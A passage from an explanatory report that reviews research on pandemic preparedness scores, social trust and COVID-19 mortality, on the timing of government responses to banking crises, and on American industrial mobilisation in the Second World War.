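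Ledesma and colleagues used the same institute's estimates as Bollyky and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion, partly because Bollyky and colleagues set a stricter threshold for statistical significance. The 9.1% figure passes the usual 5% threshold but would fail theirs. They also adjusted for more background factors and ran their main analysis well into the vaccine period.

The correction depends on a model. Where few deaths are registered, the institute fills the gap with predictions based on other facts about the country, so some of the pattern may come from those predictions. Ledesma and colleagues checked this by comparing reported COVID-19 deaths with three different estimates of excess deaths. Countries with better scores had more complete death counts according to the institute's estimates, but estimates by the WHO and *The Economist* showed no clear link.

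*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) avoids most of this modelling. It uses only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, and compares deaths in each pandemic year with the trend before 2020. Across all 59 countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the paper separates advanced economies from emerging ones, the association weakens, and in most years it is no longer statistically significant in either group.

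The table shows how this can happen, using invented countries and death figures. Its average scores, 58 and 47, are close to the real averages for the two groups.

| Country | Group | Preparedness score | Excess mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Advanced | 50 | 5% |
| B | Advanced | 58 | 5% |
| C | Advanced | 66 | 5% |
| D | Emerging | 39 | 15% |
| E | Emerging | 47 | 15% |
| F | Emerging | 55 | 15% |

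Across all six countries the correlation is −0.64, and a fitted line suggests that ten more points of preparedness would lower excess mortality by 3.8 percentage points. Yet within each group the score makes no difference. Country E would have no reason to expect fewer deaths if it spent heavily to raise its score from 47 to 57. The score seems to predict mortality only because it helps distinguish rich countries from poorer ones, and something else about rich countries lowers their mortality. This is called confounding, and it distorted the early studies in the opposite direction because rich countries also had older populations and counted their deaths more completely.

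The real data are less clear-cut. With 59 countries split into two groups, a modest benefit could easily go undetected. But two of the index's six categories, early detection and risk environment, still predicted lower excess mortality in 2021 when Jang and colleagues put all six into one model along with economic status.

Risk environment is hard to separate from wealth. Advanced economies averaged 76 on it and emerging ones 60, while countries within each group typically differed from their average by only 7 points. It also combines effective government, social conditions and trust, so a government couldn't tell from its score which of these to improve. Early detection is more promising. Advanced economies averaged 54 and emerging ones 43, but countries within each group typically differed from their average by about 18 points, so there are many poorer countries with good detection and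 richer ones without it. However, Bollyky and colleagues found no benefit from the detection component, and Jang and colleagues warn against treating the effects of the six categories as independent because the categories overlap.

Most of these reanalyses are also weak tests of prediction, because they seem to use scores produced after the pandemic began. Jang and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index, whose scorers had already seen countries respond to the pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used that edition too, though they report similar results on data completeness with the 2019 edition. Markovic and colleagues give the American score for 2019 as 76, which suggests that they used revised scores, since the figure published in October 2019 was 83.5 and the top score in the 2021 edition was almost exactly 76. Bollyky and colleagues used the 2019 edition, so their analysis is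 closer to a true forecast, and its results are the least favourable to the index.

WHO and the index's compilers designed these tools to find gaps, as Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge. It is useful for a country to learn that it has too few laboratories, even if its total score doesn't predict how well it will fare in a pandemic.

### Does the trust finding hold up?

A pandemic that goes badly may reduce people's trust. The surveys that Bollyky and colleagues used date from 2017 to 2021, so some respondents had probably already seen how their government and neighbours behaved during it. *COVID-SCORE*, a survey in 19 badly affected countries, found that people rated their government's response lower where there were more cases per person (correlation −0.36). *Fear of COVID-19 is associated with trust, subjective numeracy* (Chung, Teasell and colleagues, 2023) cites one study in which the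 pandemic reduced trust in other people and another in which that trust rose.

Trust measured before the pandemic avoids this problem. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Marziali, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) compared trust in 374 counties with COVID-19 deaths up to October 2021. It measured trust by averaging each county's answers from 2002 to 2018 in the General Social Survey, a national survey that asks whether "most people can be trusted or that you can't be too careful". Counties with more trust had fewer deaths, after adjustment for age, income, inequality, race, insurance, population density and voting.

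The difference was small, though. By the study's estimate, a county where half of people trust others would have about 6 fewer deaths per 100,000 than one where a quarter do. A Republican vote share ten points higher was associated with about 33 more deaths per 100,000. The trust figures are rough because they come from only about 29 respondents per county over 16 years, and rough measurement tends to make an effect look smaller than it is.

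*Trust* (Reiersen, Roll and colleagues, 2022) compared survey answers from 2018 with confirmed COVID-19 deaths up to September 2021. It started with 127 countries and had complete data for 107. Countries with 1% higher trust in government had 0.6% fewer deaths, and those with 1% higher trust in scientists had 3.6% fewer. But countries where people's trust in their neighbours was 1% higher had 2.1% more deaths.

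Trusting other people could plausibly be dangerous in a pandemic, because someone who thinks well of the neighbours may forget that they can carry a virus. Reiersen and colleagues cite a survey in Norway in which people who trusted others worried less about the pandemic and were less willing to follow the rules, while people who trusted the government followed more of them. But trusting others could also help. In experiments where a group benefits only if its members contribute, most people contribute as long as they expect others to, and masks and isolation work in much the same way.

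Reiersen and colleagues may also have reached different results from Bollyky and colleagues because they used confirmed deaths, which undercount the true toll. They found more deaths in richer countries, as one would expect if poorer countries missed many of theirs. Trust may affect the count directly. Ledesma and colleagues found that, after adjusting for income, countries with high trust in health workers recorded about 4.5 times as large a share of their infections as countries with none, perhaps because people who trust medical staff are more willing to get tested. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, looked mainly at advanced countries, which count deaths relatively well, and found that both interpersonal trust and trust in government were associated with fewer deaths.

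Someone in a close-knit village may trust everyone nearby and no one beyond it, so trust in neighbours is a poor substitute for trust in most people. The standard survey question asks whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful", and during the pandemic a person who chose the second answer might have been thinking about infection. In Norway, that question showed trust falling after the outbreak, while questions that didn't mention caution suggested a small rise. A survey taken during a health emergency may therefore not be comparable with one taken before it.

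Some countries also did well without much trust. Reiersen and colleagues report that in surveys from 2005 to 2013, about 74% of Norwegians said that most people can be trusted, compared with 3% of Filipinos. Yet Bollyky and colleagues list the Philippines, Burundi and the Dominican Republic among the countries that kept standardised infection and fatality rates low despite poor preparedness scores. Those low rates may partly reflect weak data, but they are evidence against the claim that a country needs high trust to cope.

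The evidence for trust in government is more consistent than the evidence for interpersonal trust. Trust in government was associated with better outcomes in all three international studies that measured it (Bollyky, Reiersen and Casey), even though they used different surveys and outcomes. The estimated benefit of interpersonal trust is larger, but it depends more on how researchers ask about trust and which deaths they count.

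### Did acting early save lives?

Acting early should help, because if infections double every three and a half days, restrictions that begin a week earlier have a quarter as many infections to contain. But it is much harder to show from national records that faster governments had fewer deaths.

*Regulation and Trust* (Oksanen, Kaakinen and colleagues, 2020) compared daily deaths in 25 European countries from 22 January to 14 April 2020 with the answers of 47,802 people to an existing survey of social attitudes. Countries whose people had little trust in institutions before the outbreak, including Italy, had higher death rates. According to a summary of these results in *All We Need Is Trust*, a study of Italian institutions, governments in those countries also introduced restrictions later, which added to their death toll. Some of the apparent benefit of trust may therefore have come from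 earlier restrictions.

Oksanen and colleagues measured delay from a country's first confirmed death, and this choice of starting point strongly affects which governments look quick. Suppose two governments close schools on 13 March. One country had its first death on 22 February and the other on 10 March, so their delays are 20 days and 3 days. But the second government had two extra weeks to watch events in the first country, so its shorter delay may reflect more warning rather than faster decisions. Measuring from a common date, such as the first WHO alert, would have the opposite problem, because it would rate the two governments as equally quick even though the first faced the danger much sooner.

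Trust might slow a government's response. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Devine, Gaskell and colleagues, 2021), a review of early research, describes one view that governments of trusting societies impose milder or later rules because they rely on citizens to act responsibly. Trust may also determine how much a government's decision achieves. Reiersen and colleagues cite research showing that when European governments announced lockdowns in March 2020, people cut back on non-essential trips considerably more in high-trust regions around that time.

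Research on how strict the rules were is easier to find than research on how early governments imposed them. *In trust we trust* (Zaki, Nicoli and colleagues, 2022) concludes that strict measures were central to limiting excess deaths. But strictness is a poor measure of speed, since a government that acts late may need stricter rules to regain control.

A few countries had fewer deaths than they would have expected without a pandemic, and Karlinsky and Kobak think lockdown measures are a likely reason. New Zealand still had fewer deaths than projected over the whole of 2020 to 2022, according to *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (2026). Vietnam, which scored only 49.1 on the preparedness index, mostly kept its daily cases in single digits until April 2021. Then the more contagious delta variant arrived, and by September the country had more than 13,000 cases a day despite one of the world's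 strictest lockdowns. Early control delayed Vietnam's large outbreak by about a year, and how much that delay helped depended largely on how many people could get a vaccine before it ended.

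## Does fast government action limit the damage of a financial crisis?

Banking crises are more common than pandemics like COVID-19, so researchers can compare many fast and slow government responses. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, count 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases.

A bank lends out most of its depositors' money for years at a time, yet it promises to repay them whenever they ask. If too many ask at once, even a sound bank runs short of cash and has to sell its loans cheaply. The losses can make it insolvent, owing more than its assets are worth. Depositors at similar banks then start withdrawing too. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Over the next two days, Signature Bank in New York lost about a fifth of its deposits. About 90%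 of the deposits at each bank were uninsured.

A government can stop a bank run quickly by lending the bank cash or guaranteeing its debts. Neither measure repairs an insolvent bank. That requires recapitalisation, in which the government or private investors buy new shares in the bank so that its assets again exceed its debts by a safe margin.

### Why weak banks lend badly

*Bank recapitalization and economic recovery after financial crises* (Homar and van Wijnbergen, 2017) models what a bank with almost no capital does with bad loans. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a bank has lent 100 and owes depositors 92, and loans totaling 20 go bad. If the bank calls in the bad loans now, it recovers 12. If it renews them, there is a 40% chance that the borrowers repay all 20 and a 60% chance that they repay nothing, for an average of 8, so calling them in is clearly better for the economy.

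Calling in the loans is worse for the bank's owners, because the bank then has 92 and owes 92, which leaves them nothing. If the bank renews the loans, the owners have a 40% chance of keeping 8, and if the gamble fails, the depositors (or whoever insures them) bear the loss. The bank therefore becomes what economists call a zombie, which keeps lending to failing firms while healthier firms go without credit.

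Now suppose the government puts in 10 and the bank uses it to repay some depositors. Calling in the loans leaves the owners, who now include the government, with 10. Gambling gives them 7.2 on average, so the bank stops gambling. An injection of 5 would narrowly fail, because gambling would still be worth 5.2 and calling in the loans only 5. The money also has to arrive before the bank renews the loans, because after that it only covers the losses. This is the theoretical case for speed, and it applies much more to recapitalisation than to guarantees, which keep a zombie bank open without changing its incentives.

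### Did recapitalisation shorten recessions?

Homar and van Wijnbergen collected data on 69 systemic banking crises since 1980 and could use 53 of them to estimate how long recessions last. Governments mostly make large capital injections in severe crises, which last longer anyway, so a simple comparison makes rescues look harmful. Recessions lasted 6.8 quarters on average where governments injected a lot of capital and 4.7 where they didn't.

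To correct for this, the model splits severity into the size of the original shock and a pattern of recovery over time that all crises share. The size of the shock differs between crises and may influence whether a government steps in. Nobody can observe it directly, so the model uses each crisis's average level of intervention as a proxy. It then estimates whether a recession becomes more likely to end in the quarters after a recapitalisation.

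In the corrected estimates, the expected recession in a severe crisis lasts 12.2 quarters without recapitalisation and 4.6 if the government recapitalises the banks in the third quarter. In a mild crisis, it lasts 5.3 quarters without recapitalisation and 3.0 with it. For the crises of 2007 to 2014 alone, recapitalisation shortens a severe recession from 14 quarters to 6. Guarantees had no clear effect, as the theory predicts.

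The raw averages point the other way, so the result depends on the correction. But the correction uses the average level of intervention over the whole recession, which rises if the recession drags on after a rescue. That average therefore partly measures the outcome it is meant to help explain, which could exaggerate the benefit. The model also assumes that governments don't react to news about severity that arrives after the original shock. It compares a rescue with no rescue, rather than an early rescue with a late one. Speed matters in the model because the benefit begins only in the quarter after the injection, so each quarter of delay means another quarter without it.

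### Some tools work better later

*Dealing with bank distress* (Adler and Boissay, 2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, tests timing more directly. It records the quarter in which governments and central banks introduced each of more than 300 measures in 29 countries. It dates the start of each episode of distress mainly from a crash in bank share prices. Many lists of crises date the start partly by when the government acted, which can make a slow response look fast.

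Adler and Boissay then paired episodes that began in similar conditions. They checked more than 70 economic variables, such as house prices and household debt, at four dates before or at the start of each episode, and counted how many abnormal values two episodes shared. The United States in 2007 and Sweden in 2008, for example, form a pair because both had unusually high private debt and foreign borrowing. If two countries start out alike and one introduces more measures, the difference in their later growth may show the effect of the extra measures. The table gives the estimated effect of one additional scheme on annual growth, in percentage points.

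| Type of scheme | Introduced in the first year | Introduced in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank lending to banks | **+0.34** | +0.02 |
| Guarantees of bank debts | +0.11 | +0.26 |
| Moving bad loans into a separate company | −0.15 | **+0.43** |
| Central bank purchases of assets | **+0.47** | **+1.00** |

Only the bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level. Central bank lending helps in the first year, when banks are short of cash, but does nothing in the second, when the remaining problem is usually insolvency. Separating out bad loans seems to help only in the second year, once banks have admitted which loans are bad. So a government that acts quickly still needs to know what kind of problem the banks have.

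These estimates are weaker than they look, because the 385 pairs come from only 62 episodes and the analysis counts schemes without regard to their size. In the same analysis, each national recapitalisation scheme was associated with growth 1.16 points lower. Adler and Boissay treat such schemes as a sign of severe distress rather than a cause of slow growth, and note that few banks joined some of them. This interpretation is reasonable, but it means that the estimated effect of recapitalisation has opposite signs in two careful studies, depending on how they allow for the severity of the crisis.

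### Institutions or money?

In *Resolving systemic financial crisis*, Claessens, Klingebiel and Laeven (2004) find that countries recovered faster if they had less corruption, stronger law and order, and a better legal system and bureaucracy. Higher government spending on the crisis did not speed recovery. *The political economy of financial crisis policy* cites Detragiache and Ho (2010), who similarly found that costlier rescues were often followed by slower recoveries.

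Recapitalisation could still have a large benefit. Spending on a crisis includes emergency loans to banks that should have closed, and payments on guarantees after those banks failed. Claessens and colleagues found that crises cost more when governments relied on emergency lending and guarantees, or relaxed the rules for weak banks. A government that waits two years and then pays for everything spends a lot despite acting slowly. Severe crises also cost more and last longer, which would make spending look useless even if it helped.

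Their result supports general measures of government more than Bollyky and colleagues' pandemic findings did. But a rating from before a crisis may go out of date during it. Sever (2022), in *Financial crises and institutional quality*, found that countries whose institutions weakened during a banking crisis suffered long-lasting losses of output beyond those expected from the crisis and the weakening separately. He found no such extra loss in currency crises or government debt crises. The extra losses were larger in countries less open to foreign finance, where recovery may depend more on the government's own decisions. Causation may also run the other way, since a deep recession can bring down governments and damage courts or agencies.

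Good institutions don't guarantee that a country will resolve a banking crisis quickly. In an earlier article, Laeven and Valencia reported that crises in advanced economies lasted about twice as long on average as those elsewhere. They suggest that rich countries can support the economy with low interest rates and public borrowing, which makes dealing with troubled banks less urgent, though they acknowledge that these countries also had larger shocks and financial systems. In *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited*, Laeven and Valencia (2018) note that poorer countries tended to delay by lending to troubled banks for much longer before recapitalising them, possibly because weak regulators were slow to recognise insolvency.

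### How many people have to agree?

A veto player is a person or body whose consent a decision needs, such as a president, a second chamber of parliament or a coalition partner. *Political influences on the costs of banking crises in emerging market economies* (Angkinand Prabha and Willett, 2008) found that banking crises reduced output more in countries with either too few veto players or too many. On this account, too many veto players can keep a rescue from being approved, while a ruler who faces too few can easily withdraw a guarantee, so depositors have little reason to believe it.

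Keefer (2001), in *Banking crises and the effect of political checks and balances*, found a further benefit of veto players in 40 crises. Governments with more of them gave less public money to banks and were less likely to leave insolvent banks alone. He argues that bankers who want favours have to share the proceeds among everyone whose consent they need. As more people's consent is needed, each politician's share shrinks until it is no longer worth the risk of losing office. The effect was weaker in countries with large financial sectors, where there was more to share.

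Keefer's data include one of the few direct measures of delay. It records whether regulators relaxed the rules, or failed to enforce them, for at least twelve months after learning that banks were insolvent. They did so in 26 of the 40 crises. If Keefer is right, many of these delays had little to do with how many people had to agree, because some officials could have acted but had reasons not to.

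Veto players are easy to count before a crisis, which makes them an attractive indicator, but the count can be badly wrong. The database that Keefer used lists seven for Malaysia because its governing coalition had many parties, although he describes that coalition as monolithic. In Sweden, the government and the main opposition party agreed in September 1992 to guarantee the whole banking system, even though the government was a minority coalition of four parties and might have seemed prone to deadlock.

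### Sweden, Japan and the United States

Homar and van Wijnbergen give dates for all three countries. The capital figures in the table are shares of total bank assets.

| | Sweden | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major distress begins | September 1991 | November 1997 | December 2007 |
| Most of the public capital injected by | April–June 1992 | After the recession | October–December 2008 |
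| Public capital by the end of the recession | 3.3% | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| Public capital over the whole crisis | 5.3% | 0.75% | 1.4% |
| Length of the recession | 8 quarters | 3 quarters | 6 quarters |

Sweden took seven to nine months from the first major distress to its main recapitalisation, and the United States took ten to twelve. Japan made a small capital injection in March 1998 and a much larger one in March 1999, sixteen months after the starting date in the table and after its recession had officially ended.

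Japan is the best-known example of harmful delay in a financial crisis, but by length of recession it did best. That measure misses Japan's main loss, which was years of slow growth, because a recession ends in this dataset when the economy grows for two quarters in a row, however weakly. Laeven and Valencia attribute part of that "lost decade" to banks that put off dealing with bad loans. Japan's capital injections were also so small that Homar and van Wijnbergen's method puts it among the mild crises without a significant recapitalisation.

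The starting dates are debatable too. Japanese share prices peaked at the end of 1989, and bad loans built up for most of the following decade. If the count starts with the crash in share and land prices, Japan took around eight years or more to act, rather than sixteen months. A later starting date would shorten the American delay. The United States put capital into its largest banks only six weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008.

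Dates for each step are more informative than the total response time. The House of Representatives rejected the first American rescue bill on 29 September 2008. Congress passed a revised bill on 3 October, and the Treasury bought its first bank shares on 28 October. It took ten months to get from distress to a binding decision, and another 25 days to make the first payment. The Treasury could carry out a rescue quickly, but it had no legal power to buy bank shares until Congress granted it, and Congress acted only after a panic.

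### Powers prepared in advance

Legislators can shorten the first of those intervals by approving emergency powers in advance. In March 2023, American officials protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank within three days of the run. They used an exception that Congress had written into banking law in 1991, which lets the deposit insurer exceed its normal limits if a bank's failure threatens the whole system. The central bank also opened a new lending programme for other banks. Laeven and Valencia (2026) credit this early action with stopping the runs from spreading.

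Legal powers to intervene in banks are unusually easy to measure before a shock, because anyone can read the law and check who may close a bank, guarantee its debts or buy its shares, and how many people must approve. But the law doesn't show whether officials will use those powers. *Financial Restructuring in Banking and Corporate-Sector Crises*, by Claessens, Klingebiel and Laeven, concludes that success depends mostly on a consistent framework for restructuring both banks and the companies that owe them money, and that governments often lack one.

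International agreements can save time in the same way. In 2008, many European banks had borrowed in dollars and could not renew the loans. Their own central banks could create euros or pounds but not dollars. The US Federal Reserve supplied dollars through swap lines. It traded dollars for another central bank's currency, and both agreed to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The foreign central bank then lent the dollars to its own banks, which it knew better than the Federal Reserve did, and bore the loss if they failed to repay.

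The Federal Reserve opened its first swap lines of the crisis in December 2007 and eventually had them with 14 central banks. By the end of 2008 it was lending more than $500 billion through them. In 2013, six central banks made their lines permanent, so in March 2020 they only had to cut the price and offer dollars more often. The Federal Reserve reopened temporary lines with nine others within days. The damage the lines prevented is hard to estimate because central banks used them alongside many other measures. But the lines show that institutions can settle the terms of cooperation in a calm period and use them at short notice. Countries outside the permanent group still depend on the Federal Reserve to decide during a crisis whether to open a line for them.

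### Stress tests and the supply of information

By early 2009, the largest American banks had received public capital, but investors still couldn't tell which of them were solvent. This kind of uncertainty leads lenders to avoid sound banks along with bad ones. The Federal Reserve and other regulators therefore ran a stress test, which estimates how much a bank would lose in a recession worse than the one forecasters expect. They applied the same scenario to the 19 largest banks and had about 150 examiners, analysts and economists check the banks' own estimates.

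On 7 May 2009, the regulators published the results for each bank by name. They estimated that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over two years and told ten of them to add a total of $75 billion in capital. The Treasury had already promised to supply any capital that private investors would not. This probably made the results more believable, because regulators could admit that a bank was weak without causing it to fail. Most of the banks then raised the money privately.

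A European stress test in July 2010 had much less effect. Only seven of 91 banks failed it, and together they needed €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the Irish state needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A stress test restores trust only if the scenario is harsh enough for some important banks to do badly, and if somebody has the money to deal with them.

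Soon after the stress test results came out in May 2009, American banks could raise capital that investors had previously been unwilling to provide. The recession ended in June, but this is weaker evidence that the tests helped, because the government had also begun a large spending programme in February and the Federal Reserve was buying assets on a huge scale. Regulators needed skilled staff and access to the banks' records to produce the results in about ten weeks.

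### The crises that didn't happen

Early in a crisis, officials don't know how bad it will become. Adler and Boissay quote Timothy Geithner, who ran the US Treasury during the stress tests, on the "inevitable fog of diagnosis", in which the same turmoil may be a healthy correction or the start of a collapse. Officials also struggle to tell a bank that is short of cash from one that is insolvent, and Laeven and Valencia (2026) suggest this is one reason governments keep lending for so long. Governments that act fast can therefore end up rescuing banks that didn't need it, or lending to banks that should close.

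How often early action works is hard to measure from standard lists of financial crises, because the clearest successes never become crises. Laeven and Valencia, for example, don't count the American bank failures of 2023 as a systemic crisis. Emergency lending peaked at about 1% of bank liabilities, well below their 5% threshold, partly because officials acted early. Studies that use such lists therefore leave out the governments that acted fastest and include those that acted too late to prevent a crisis.

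In *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space*, Metrick and Schmelzing (2021) searched historical records for government interventions, starting with one in Rome in the year 33, whether or not anyone had recorded a crisis at the time. Of the 911 episodes they found, 455 appear in none of the four main lists of crises. In the five years after these unlisted episodes, countries lost output worth 9.2% of a year's GDP, compared with 17.6% after the listed ones. The unlisted episodes may include crises that governments prevented, crises that historians overlooked, and false alarms in which little would have happened anyway. Until researchers can separate these groups, the smaller loss is weak evidence that early action works.

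A successful rescue can also make the next crisis more likely, because bankers and large depositors who expect the government to save them have less reason to be careful. Neither Homar and van Wijnbergen nor Adler and Boissay account for this effect, so if this effect is large, their results overstate the net benefit of intervention. Guarantees can also last far longer than the panic they were meant to stop. Laeven and Valencia report that Mexico's 1993 guarantee remained partly in force until 2003, and that European Union governments still had €120 billion of crisis guarantees outstanding at the end of 2016.

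Homar and van Wijnbergen argue that the extra risk depends on the terms banks expect and on how strictly regulators supervise them in the meantime. A law that makes shareholders bear losses before the public does, and bars dividends until the bank has recovered, would let officials act within days without promising shareholders a free rescue. Such terms are much harder to negotiate over a weekend with a bank that is about to fail.

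## What allowed states to mobilise their economies for war within months?

A government can rescue a bank with money and legal powers, but an army also needs aircraft, ships and ammunition, which take months to build however much money there is. The United States, the best-known example of a country that built them quickly, started from very little. *Industrial Mobilization* says that soldiers on manoeuvres in 1939 and 1940 used broomsticks in place of rifles. In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft, which seemed nearly impossible. In 1944 alone, factories delivered almost twice that number.

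The table's aircraft counts are official figures from *Aircraft and Equipment* and include some American-financed production in Canada. The munitions estimates come from *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988).

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American military aircraft | 6,028 | 19,445 | 47,675 | 85,433 | 95,272 |
| Munitions, United States ($ billion, 1944 prices) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
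| Munitions, Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Munitions, Germany | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Munitions, Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |

American munitions output more than quadrupled in 1942, the first full year after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But orders had been rising since 1940 and output kept growing until 1944, so although the country redirected its economy within months, it took years to reach full production.

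### Who gets the steel?

Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 under Donald Nelson. It divided scarce materials among war producers, while the army and navy signed their own contracts. At first the Board relied mainly on priority ratings, which let a factory with a higher-rated order get materials before one with a lower-rated order. The ratings did not limit how much each customer could take, and the Board had let the military issue many of them.

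Suppose a mill can make 100 tons of steel. The navy and the army each place a top-rated order for 60 tons, and a machine-tool maker places a lower-rated order for 15. If the navy ordered first, it gets 60 tons, the army gets 40 and the toolmaker gets nothing. Nobody has checked whether the navy can use 60 tons this year, or whether a tank factory can run without new tools.

Similar problems occurred across the economy. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history from 1946, describes shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months while escort vessels urgently needed it. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines stopped briefly because materials ran out. Time magazine reported that year that the Board had little idea what had happened to much of the 85 million tons of steel for which it had issued priorities.

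The Board then tried to ration materials plant by plant. Under its Production Requirements Plan, each large contractor reported its needs and stocks, and officials in Washington told it how much metal it could buy. The reports exposed large hoards, but industrialists and the army complained that no central office could run thousands of factories this way.

Ferdinand Eberstadt, a new vice chairman, brought together the critics and British advisers who already ran a steel rationing system. They produced the Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced on 2 November 1942. The plan controlled only steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that controlling those metals was enough to steer most of the rest of industry.

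Every quarter, the army, the navy and the other agencies that needed metal stated their requirements. There were fourteen such agencies by August 1943 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). A committee cut the requests to fit the supply and gave each agency a fixed amount. The agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed portions on to their suppliers. In the example above, the navy might get 45 tons, the army 40 and the toolmaker 15. If the navy then wanted more steel for one ship, it had to take the steel from another ship.

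This design placed each decision with someone who had the information to make it. The Board knew the total supply, the navy knew which ships mattered most, and a shipyard knew which supplier was late. But the design didn't ration parts such as valves and motors, so a ship with plenty of steel could still wait for a turbine. The Board added schedules for scarce parts in February 1943, and a year later simplified some procedures because the paperwork had become unworkable.

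The new plan took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July, well after the steepest rise in output. Harrison describes the first year's growth as almost entirely unregulated. The plan probably helped industry run near its limit in 1943 and 1944, but it came too late to have caused the earlier growth. *Full Tide of War* calls the whole system of controls an extraordinary success, but it is a government's assessment of its own work.

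### The feasibility dispute

Better rationing could not help if planned production exceeded what the country could make. The War Production Board's three-member Planning Committee, chaired by the economist Robert Nathan, tried to estimate that limit. Simon Kuznets, who ran the committee's research section, had led the team that produced the first federal estimates of national income in the 1930s.

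National accounts add up everything an economy produces and show who uses it. To find the limit on war production, the economists estimated total output at full effort, subtracted what civilians and essential industry needed, and checked the remainder against supplies of labour and raw materials. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the first results, from 20 February 1942: the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105 to $110 billion. The schedules already came to $47 billion, and *Full Tide of War* puts the total higher, at about $60 billion. Nelson had decided to aim for the higher goal anyway.

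On 6 October, Nathan told the Board that the programmes for 1943 added up to $115 billion, some $45 billion more than the economy could manage. The military risked unbalanced output as well as missed targets. Factories ran ahead on easy items and fell behind on hard ones, so the army could end up with tanks that had no guns. General Brehon Somervell, who ran army supply, attacked the analysis. He lost the argument, according to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, and Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the military chiefs to revise their programme.

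The economists' forecast for 1942 was good, with actual production about 10% above their estimate and far below the $60 billion that the services wanted. Nathan and Kuznets did much worse on aircraft, judging that the country lacked the capacity to reach Roosevelt's goal. National accounts are better at showing that a set of plans can't all be met than at predicting how far one favoured industry can grow.

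It is harder to say how much the dispute changed. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes a key decision on the size of the forces as a result of the dispute. But the army's supply programme for 1942 stood at $62 billion in February and did not reach its final level of $31 billion until 12 November. The year was nearly over by then, so that cut mostly reflected what had already happened. The cuts for 1943 came early enough to matter, though nobody can observe how that year would have gone with impossible targets.

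The committee relied on national accounts, which Kuznets had developed earlier for other purposes and which the government could hardly have invented in the spring of 1942. It also had access to military schedules, reported directly to Nelson and had no programme of its own to defend. Supply officers, by contrast, routinely exaggerated their needs, and some tried to finish equipment in 1942 that would then have sat in storage for two years. Even with accurate numbers, it took about eight months to change the targets, because Nelson had to persuade the people whose plans the numbers contradicted.

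### Can pressure make factories more productive?

Factories can respond to an overload by finding better ways to work. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, tested this with monthly reports that American aircraft makers had to send to the air force. The data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. They record how many hours of work went into the last plane of each month, so changes in price don't distort the results. Ilzetzki measures productivity as

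*A* = *Q* / (*K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)),

where *Q* is the number of aircraft, *K* is the floor space in use and *L* is hours of work. Across the industry, floor space and hours each rose to about 2.5 times their level of January 1942, while the number of aircraft rose to 3.5 times. That works out at about 40% more aircraft from the same space and labour, and the aircraft were also getting bigger.

Large orders may not have caused this improvement, because the government preferred to buy from plants that were already improving. To address this, Ilzetzki uses the fact that military strategy determined the mix of aircraft. For example, after the Americans lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt in August 1943, commanders became convinced that bombers needed fighter escorts. Plants that made fighters then got more orders for reasons unrelated to their own efficiency. Ilzetzki therefore predicts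 each plant's orders from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, and uses only the predicted part to estimate the effect of orders.

A plant that received 10% more orders became about 3% more productive within a year. Productivity gains were 60% to 100% larger at plants that were already using their buildings intensively. These plants replaced near-handmade methods with production lines, moved work to subcontractors, and limited the rise in absenteeism better than other plants.

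The busiest plants may have differed in other ways, although the result holds when Ilzetzki allows for their age. Even at the peak in late 1942, the typical plant operated at only 52% of what it could have produced by running around the clock, compared with a normal 35%. A 3% gain covers less than a third of a 10% increase in orders, so the plant still had to find more workers, hours and space. This fits the economists' warning, since pressure helps a factory that can get metal and parts, but impossible totals across the whole economy leave it without them.

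Wartime contracts also rewarded political connections. *Wartime Controls, Political Connections, and the Pricing of Zaibatsu Rents in Japan* (2026) cites research showing that well-connected firms earned excess returns in Nazi Germany, Vichy France and the wartime United States. Ilzetzki notes that American law capped markups, at 4% by the end of the war, and that most aircraft makers had lower profit margins than in peacetime. A cap limits what a firm earns on each contract but doesn't ensure that the best firm gets it. Most aircraft contracts also reimbursed firms for all their costs, so the government had to rely on auditors to catch waste.

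### Wealth or administration?

The United States' success in mobilising its economy may have had little to do with its administrators. Harrison (2004) finds in *Why the Rich Won* that prewar income per person explains three fifths of the variation in wartime production across 20 national records from the two world wars, and that plans and preparations had little identifiable influence.

Evidence of waste supports his case. In 1917, a German minister complained of half-finished factories with no coal or workers, and American officers gave a very similar warning in March 1942. The waste helped to worsen Germany's economic decline, but the United States was rich enough to absorb it, so American output is a poor guide to how well officials managed mobilisation.

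But some of the apparent effect of income per person may come from state capacity rather than wealth, since Harrison notes that poor countries usually lacked the efficient government and financial services needed to direct resources. The sample is also small and leaves out Italy in the First World War, whose official figures would weaken the pattern. The Soviet Union mobilised resources in the Second World War far faster than its income would predict, through a command system that could take them from households. The kind of industry also matters. *Engines of Power* (2021) credits Allied output largely to mass production, including British "shadow factories" that the state paid for and private manufacturers ran.

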